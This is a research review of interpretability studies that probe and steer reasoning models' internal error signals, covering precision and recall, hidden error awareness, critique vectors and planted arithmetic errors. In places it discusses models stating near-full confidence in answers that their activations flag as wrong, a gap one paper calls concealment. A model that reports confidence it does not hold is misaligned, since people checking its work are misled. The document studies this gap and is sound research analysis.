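Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that follow a real error, and recall is the share of real errors that cause an alarm. The weekend study's author lists both as untested. The highest activations in the model's unedited reasoning seemed to fall on errors, but they give little information about precision at a threshold low enough to catch most errors, and none about recall.

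As with the word "wait", precision depends heavily on how often errors occur. Suppose 2% of steps are wrong, and the feature is active on 90% of wrong steps and 10% of correct ones. In 10,000 steps, it would raise 180 true alarms on the 200 wrong steps and 980 false alarms on the 9,800 correct ones, so its precision would be 180 / 1,160, or about 16%. This hypothetical detector has a d′ of 2.56, about twice the 1.29 that *Inherited, Not Invented* found for the word "wait" at the end of its main training run. For half of its alarms to be correct while it still catches 90% of errors, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1.8%.

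No later study appears to have measured precision and recall for the weekend study's direction. The closest measurement is in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), which trained a probe on plain sums and applied it to steps in school word problems. Of the 200 steps the probe flagged, 178 were wrong, a precision of 89%. The model made these mistakes itself, so the probe could not have relied on signs of tampering. But precision depends on the share of steps that are wrong. If half of the tested steps were wrong, a probe with the same hit and false-alarm rates would have a precision of only about 14% on text where 2% of steps are wrong.

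Precision also depends on what counts as an error. If a chain of thought gives 17 × 4 as 58, the later step 340 + 58 = 398 adds correctly but has a wrong result because it inherits the error. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) tested a detector that works on the text of a chain of thought, and 44.48% of its false positives were errors carried over from earlier steps. On two of the samples, the detector caught every error but had a precision below 0.1. Experimenters studying an internal feature should label original and inherited errors separately, to help show whether the feature responds to errors in general or only to new mistakes.

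Recall is harder to measure than precision. To estimate precision, someone can read a few hundred steps where the feature is active. Reading steps where it is inactive is an inefficient way to find missed errors. In the example above, only 20 of the 8,840 steps without an alarm are wrong, so a sample of 200 would contain fewer than one error on average. A better method is to find errors without using the feature, for instance with a program that recalculates every equation in the model's unedited reasoning, and then measure the projection at each error.

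## Errors the model registers but does not correct

Reasoning models sometimes make a mistake and continue without correcting it. These cases can show whether a feature detects errors or only starts corrections. In the weekend study, the author looked for them by finding where the layer-20 direction was most active in reasoning that the model had written without any altered number. Many of these places were mistakes after which the model started a new line with "Wait", but the highest activation the author found was on a clear error that the model never corrected. The author concluded that the direction detects errors and that later parts of the network determine whether the model corrects them.

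Such a case helps distinguish a feature that detects errors from one that triggers corrections. In the table, the predicted results for the two are the same in the first and last rows but differ in the two middle rows.

| What happens in the trace | If the feature detects errors | If the feature triggers corrections |
|---|---|---|
| An error, then a correction | High | High |
| An error, then no correction | High | Low |
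| A correct step, then "Wait" | Low | High |
| A correct step, then no "Wait" | Low | Low |

One example from the second row proves little, because a trigger may make a correction likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose the feature is purely a trigger, and the model writes "Wait" 80% of the time when the feature is strongly active. There would still be a 20% chance that no correction followed the strongest activation.

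The surprise interpretation also explains the example. A model that samples its tokens occasionally picks an improbable one, and some of these are mistakes, so a feature that tracks surprise could peak on them.

A better test would start from errors found without the feature, as a measurement of recall does, and sample, say, 50 continuations after each error. The share of continuations that repair the error measures how strongly the model tends to correct it. If the projection is clearly higher on errors the model almost never repairs than on correct steps, the feature does not depend on the correction. The experimenter should count silent bypasses separately.

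### A probe trained on wrong answers

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* has far more data on errors that models leave standing. It covers nine models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the one in the weekend study. The researchers built a probe for each model as follows:

1. Have the model solve 100 problems from MATH-500, always choosing the most probable next token.
2. Save the activation h at the last token of each solution, at several layers.
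3. Label the solution 1 if its final answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.
4. Fit a logistic regression, p(error) = σ(w · h + b), where σ converts any number into a probability.
5. Keep the layer with the best cross-validated AUROC.

The best layer was 27 of 36 for Qwen2.5-3B. For the R1 model it was layer 12 of 28, eight layers before the one chosen in the weekend study.

In one example, the task is to find how much milk a farmer gets in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated 260 litres a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. It rated its confidence at 5 out of 5, while the probe gave a 93.2% probability of error. Across all solutions, the model's average stated confidence was 4.55 for wrong answers and 4.87 for right ones.

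The researchers call this concealment, but a model can fail to report information without hiding it. It is also unclear whether the probe detects the faulty step, because its training label describes only the final answer. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, an automated judge found 2,017 solutions with a faulty step, and 231 of them still reached the right answer. Labels based on final answers would mark those 231 as free of errors.

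The probe could also succeed by recognising hard problems, which models get wrong more often. To control for difficulty, the researchers generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. They report the difference in average probe score as Cohen's d, which is measured in standard deviations. The last column of the table gives the equivalent AUROC, Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This conversion assumes that both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread.

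| Model | AUROC across problems | Problems with both right and wrong solutions | d on the same problem | Approximate AUROC on the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.956 | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.737 | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.811 | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.762 | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.852 | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

For Qwen2.5-3B, the AUROC falls from 0.956 to about 0.65, so much of the probe's success probably comes from differences between problems. In the R1 model, wrong solutions scored slightly lower than right ones, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.447). The researchers attribute this result to the small number of usable problems. That is a fair reason not to read much into the direction of the difference, but there is still no evidence that the probe detects errors in this model once difficulty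 is held constant.

Unfinished solutions may also have helped the probe. The paper lists limits of 512 and 1,024 generated tokens, and a solution that hits the limit has no final answer, so it would count as wrong. A probe at the last token could easily tell a finished solution from one that was cut off. This would explain why the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, had the highest AUROC (0.977) but solved only 33% of the problems, compared with 53% for Qwen2.5-3B. The paper instead suggests that larger models represent errors more clearly. Repeating the analysis on finished solutions only would settle which explanation is right.

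### Why the failed interventions do not settle the question

The paper bases its claim that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal" on four interventions, which it reports only for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. Neither is a reasoning model. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the error direction during generation | 53% → 47–56% | 60% → 60–64% |
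| Pick the solution with the lowest error score out of 12 | 62%, against 75% for a majority vote | 70%, against 75% for a majority vote |
| Ask the model to revise every solution | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Insert states from a correct solution, fully or in part | 65% → 0–52% | 33% → 7–33% |

The second and third interventions do not change the activations, so they cannot show whether the signal has a causal role. The second does test the probe where it was weak, because picking the best of 12 solutions to one problem requires distinguishing right from wrong when difficulty is constant.

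For the fourth intervention, the researchers used problems that the model solved only sometimes. They mixed activations from a correct solution into a new attempt, although the two texts do not line up token by token. In Qwen2.5-3B, an equal mixture reduced accuracy to 0%, while full replacement left it at 35%. If incompatibility between the correct states and the new text explained the drop to 0%, full replacement should have lowered accuracy at least as much. The average of two unrelated states is probably a state that the model never produces, so the 0% is poor evidence about error signals.

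In a version of the same experiment that subtracted only the error direction, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 33% to 47%. All the percentages for that model are consistent with a sample of 15 problems, so it may have solved 7 problems instead of 5. A difference of two problems in so small a sample would neither establish an effect nor rule one out.

Subtracting the direction is also an odd way to test for an error detector. If the signal is the model's response to a mistake, removing it should make the model overlook the mistake, as happened in the weekend study when its direction was clamped low. The researchers expected that removing "error" from the activations would produce correct reasoning, which would follow if the signal caused the mistakes. To improve accuracy, they would have to strengthen the signal in a model that can act on it. They should then measure whether the model revises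 the faulty step, but they measured only final accuracy.

The paper shows that activations can predict a wrong final answer better than the wording or the model's stated confidence can, and that removing the probe's direction doesn't reliably help two ordinary chat models solve more problems. Neither finding contradicts the weekend study. The R1 probe used a different label, position and layer, and the researchers did not intervene on that model. They therefore have only half the evidence needed to support their claim that reasoning training fails to close the gap between reading a signal and acting on it.

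*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* provides better evidence that researchers can read a signal without being able to use it to control the model. Probes on Gemma-2-9B predicted with up to 86.2% accuracy whether a planted error would spread to a wrong final answer. The researchers then added a probe's direction at layer 21, at a range of strengths. This changed the outcome in at most 5% of the cases where the error had spread, and random directions, used as controls, did no worse. Adding eight directions together at the strongest setting changed the outcome in 14 of 57 such cases. Gemma-2-9B is also not a reasoning model, but the result agrees with the Gemma 3 finding that, at some positions, a probe could decode the verdict but restoring the state had no effect.

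### Rechecking answers that are already right

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, a probing study from New York University, examines reasoning models and uses a more suitable label. A long chain of thought often reaches several intermediate answers. The researchers split each chain wherever a word such as "wait", "verify" or "alternatively" began a new attempt, and used another language model to judge whether the answer before each split was correct. They trained probes on the last-layer activation at the end of each piece.

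Probes that predicted whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's answers were right had an AUROC of 0.84 on MATH and 0.82 on GSM8K. A probe trained on one of these datasets worked about as well on the other, but the MATH probe reached only 0.63 on logic puzzles. The scores were also well calibrated, so about 90% of the answers rated 90% likely to be right were right. When the model had written only a tenth of the text leading up to an answer, the probe's accuracy was already 65%, compared with a peak of 79%.

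The researchers next used the probe to stop the reasoning once the probe assigned an answer a high enough probability of being correct. With a threshold of 0.85, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B used about 24% fewer tokens and solved 88.2% of the MATH problems, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. They conclude that the model represents correctness but does not fully use this information.

Most of this evidence belongs to the third row of the first table, where the model rechecks a correct step. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced 2,764 intermediate answers to 494 MATH test problems, or about 5.6 per problem. About 80% of its answers on this dataset were right, so it rechecked many answers that were already correct. A reasoning model can evidently keep checking even when the probability of error is low, and it may not start checking when that probability is high.

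The probe shares some problems with the final-answer probe. Difficulty could explain part of its success, because easy problems produce mostly right intermediate answers. The last answer in a chain also tends to be right, and the activation there may reflect that the model is about to stop. The early-stopping result doesn't exclude these explanations. Stopping according to the probe was up to 5 points more accurate than stopping every chain after the same number of answers, but a probe that only recognised hard problems would also give them more time. A more informative test would compare right and wrong answers within a single chain and leave out the last one. The study did not intervene on activations, so it cannot show whether the model uses the signal.

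### Wrong reasoning followed by a right answer

Phan and colleagues found a different kind of missing correction, in which a model can leave an error in its thinking but avoid it in its answer. They had GPT-5 write the start of a chain of thought that ended in an arithmetic error, and had a reasoning model continue from there. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. GPT-5's opening stated that 3 + 4 = 6. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used this number and ended its thinking with $20. In its answer to the user, it then calculated 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the right total, $18.

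The three R1 models, which had 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, usually reached a wrong result in their thinking but still gave the right answer. This happened in 55% to 78% of cases on GSM8K and 41% to 59% on MATH-500. They corrected the error within their thinking in fewer than 6% of GSM8K cases. Qwen3-4B did so more often, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH-500.

Phan and colleagues attribute the right answers to a "hidden critique ability", through which the model detects the error without mentioning it. They also report that such recoveries almost disappear when the error is the model's own, occurring in at most 1.9% of all problems. That figure is low partly because the models rarely ended their thinking with a wrong result. When they did so on GSM8K, they recovered in about 5% to 11% of cases, still far below the rate for planted errors. One likely reason is that a model's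 own wrong results come mostly from problems it can't solve, whereas a planted error such as 3 + 4 = 6 can spoil a problem it would otherwise find easy.

The low rate of open correction does not necessarily conflict with the weekend study, where 44% of edits made "Wait" much more likely, because a higher logit does not guarantee that the model writes the word or fixes the number. Phan and colleagues also used openings from another model, which Silver and colleagues found can suppress self-checking in at least one reasoning model.

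### The critique vector

To find a direction for the hidden ability, Phan and colleagues compared two runs on each of 1,000 GSM8K training questions. One run had correct thinking, and the other had a planted error and wrong thinking but still gave the right answer. They averaged the activations over the tokens of the final answer in each run. The critique vector at a given layer is the mean for the runs with a planted error minus the mean for the correct runs.

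They then steered each model by adding α times this vector at one layer. To choose the layer, they compared accuracy at α = 1 and α = −1 on the GSM8K training problems and kept the layer with the largest difference.

| Model | Layer | Accuracy at α = −1 | No steering | Accuracy at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21 | 25.0% | 42.4% | 63.7% |
| R1, 8B | 13 | 53.4% | 57.0% | 73.5% |
| R1, 14B | 28 | 73.7% | 81.0% | 85.6% |
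| R1, 32B | 44 | 69.7% | 79.4% | 86.3% |

Choosing the layer on these problems inflates the differences, but the effect also appeared elsewhere. On the test problems with planted errors, adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to slightly above 50%. Steering also affected how well the models found mistakes in supplied solutions. On ProcessBench, where people marked the first faulty step, adding the vector (α = 1) raised overall accuracy by 1.8 to 2.5 points, and subtracting it (α = −1) lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4.2 points.

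Some of the improvement in finding mistakes could come from a greater readiness to report them. On BIG-Bench Mistake, another set of solutions with marked errors, steering raised the share of errors that Qwen3-4B located from 52% to 56%, an increase of about 0.10 in z units. A rise in false reports from 10% to 12% of correct solutions would cancel the gain in d′. Qwen3-4B did become less accurate on correct solutions in some of the tests. Overall accuracy rose in all four models, but a greater readiness to report errors would also raise it if most of the solutions contained an error.

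As a control, the researchers steered with the model's input vector for the word "wrong", and this had only small and inconsistent effects. That vector may be much shorter than the critique vector, so random vectors as long as the critique vector would be a better control. This matters most for negative steering, because adding any vector of that length could cause the harm. The gains from positive steering are harder to explain that way.

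On ordinary benchmarks without planted errors, the gains were small. The largest on GSM8K was in Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy rose from 57.7% to 62.9%. The 57.7% baseline is puzzling because the same paper reports elsewhere that this model answers about 96% of GSM8K problems correctly. The 14-billion-parameter R1 model's accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly, from 71.3% to 70.3%.

### Does the model simply solve the problem again?

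A model could give the right answer after faulty thinking without detecting an error. The answer to the duck problem, for example, repeats the whole calculation. If reasoning models often write out the solution again in their answers without copying every number from their thinking, they will sometimes get the right result despite a planted error.

Phan and colleagues tested this with several variations. In one, they removed the question before the model wrote its answer, so that it could use only the faulty thinking. In another, they made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". They also ended the thinking immediately after the planted error, before the model could build on it. The table shows the share of GSM8K problems answered correctly despite faulty thinking.

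| Model | Standard procedure | Question removed | Answer refers to the thinking | Thinking ended at the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 12.1% | 12.2% | 80.5% |
| R1, 8B | 55.1% | 41.4% | 31.6% | 67.3% |
| R1, 14B | 77.4% | 62.0% | 55.3% | 77.6% |
| R1, 32B | 74.0% | 66.8% | 62.6% | 80.1% |

If a model recovers the correct answer without seeing the question, it isn't simply ignoring its thinking, but it may still be calculating the answer afresh. In the duck example, the thinking still contains all the necessary numbers: 16 eggs, 3 eaten, 4 used for muffins and a price of $2. A model can add 3 and 4 again from that text without first noticing that the earlier sum of 6 is wrong. Telling the model to refer to its thinking doesn't rule out a fresh calculation either.

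The last column fits a fresh calculation better than the even stronger self-correction that the researchers see in it. When the thinking ends at the first error, the model has no final result to copy and must work out the rest in its answer. On MATH-500, ending the thinking early hardly changed the R1 models' rates, which went from 41.0% to 41.6%, went from 58.2% to 58.0%, and stayed at 53.8%. If the answer depended much on the thinking, a full chain leading to a wrong result should have done more harm than a single wrong sum. The similar rates suggest that these models often solve the problem again in their answer.

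The experimenter could test this directly by adding a control in which the model gets an empty thinking block, and recording which problems it solves in its answer alone. If those are largely the same problems on which it recovers from a planted error, hidden detection would explain little of the recovery.

The weekend study's model also tends to continue with the right number without mentioning the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* planted errors in the steps that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote after its thinking. On GSM8K, the model silently bypassed the error in 83.9% of cases, openly corrected it in 10.9%, and carried it through to the final answer in 5.1%. The 10.9% may be too high, because human readers classified many of the apparent corrections in a sample from the paper's main model as silent bypasses.

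The models do not seem to have memorised the answers. When Phan and colleagues changed the names, numbers and settings of GSM8K problems, the R1 models recovered in 69% to 72% of cases. A model that solves each problem again would do just as well on these new versions.

Detecting an error could cause the model to rely less on its earlier reasoning and solve the problem again. The steering results would also fit a vector that controls how much the answer relies on earlier text. To show that detection comes first, an experimenter would need to find the signal at the planted 6, or at least before the model writes the 7 that contradicts it. Phan and colleagues averaged activations over the whole answer, so their vector includes some from after the new calculation.

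### Does the vector mark faulty text or recovery from it?

The two groups of runs used to compute the critique vector differ in their thinking as well as in whether the model recovered, so the vector might represent the presence of faulty text. Phan and colleagues tested this explanation with a probe they had trained before computing the vector, which separated the same two groups with an AUROC close to 1. They applied the probe to runs with a planted error and a wrong final answer.

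The probe apparently responds to both recovery and faulty text. It classified at least 98.6% of the recovered runs as recovered, but also 64% to 68% of the unrecovered ones. A probe that responded only to recovery should have rejected nearly all of the unrecovered runs, and one that responded only to faulty text should have accepted nearly all of them. The result is closer to the second prediction. The researchers instead conclude that the probe detects recovery, noting that 64% to 68% is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

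A new probe, trained to separate recovered from unrecovered runs that all contained a planted error, reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.86 to 0.96 on MATH-500. Faulty text alone cannot explain this, because both groups contain it. However, the answer contradicts the thinking in recovered runs and usually agrees with it in unrecovered ones. The probe could be detecting this contradiction, or the difference between easier and harder problems. It is also a different probe from the first, so its success does not show what the critique vector represents.

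The vector's connection to particular words also complicates its interpretation. When Phan and colleagues converted the vector from late layers into token scores, the highest-ranked words included "Wait" and "however" for the 32-billion-parameter R1 model and "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen3-4B. The vector could play a role in criticism, but it could also promote words of disagreement after the model has already contradicted itself.

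A cleaner experiment would compare activations at the planted number itself, using matched openings with 3 + 4 = 6 and 3 + 4 = 7. The experimenter could then check whether the difference predicts which problems the model later recovers on, after accounting for how often it solves each one without thinking. Measuring the weekend study's direction in the same runs would also be useful. If that direction is high at the 6 and the model still carries the error through its thinking, these runs would provide thousands of cases for the second row of the first table.

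### From detection to repair

An error can go uncorrected because the model did not detect it, because it detected the error but did not try to revise it, or because the revision failed. A model's stated confidence is a poor way to tell these cases apart. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, four chat models rated their confidence after every step. At the first faulty step, their average confidence that the solution was on track was 95.1% to 99.9%. Among steps at the same position in their solutions, the ratings separated steps before the first error from later ones with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.56.

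The paper interprets flat stated confidence at faulty steps as a failure to detect errors. It may equally be a failure to report them, since the probe studies found information about correctness that the models did not express. The paper includes no activation measurements, but its solutions would be well suited to them because a judge had located the first faulty step in each one. If a probe identified the errors at those steps while stated confidence stayed flat, that would show that the models had failed to report the errors, not to detect them.

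The same experiment shows that a low confidence rating can lead a model to correct an error but can also do harm. The researchers replaced the confidence ratings at the faulty step with 10% or 95%. The low rating increased the share of right answers in every model, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. At correct steps, however, a low rating reduced that share by up to 22.8 points. Even a model that revises its work when its confidence is low therefore needs a detector that distinguishes errors from correct steps.

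Doubting wrong answers more than right ones is not enough to improve accuracy either. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) asked models to reconsider their answers to MalAlgoQA, an objective question-answering task. Depending on the model, they revised wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but their accuracy did not improve. One model's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 74.1%.

A model can revise wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones and still lose accuracy, because it starts with more right answers. Suppose a model gets 750 of 1,000 questions right, then revises 2% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. It changes 15 right answers and 25 wrong ones. If all 15 become wrong and 10 of the 25 become right, the model ends with five fewer right answers, although it was five times as likely to revise a wrong answer. Even with guidance from an oracle, the model that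 had started at 75.0% accuracy reached only 77.6%, so most of its errors remained. Researchers who judge an error signal by final accuracy can therefore miss a detector that works.
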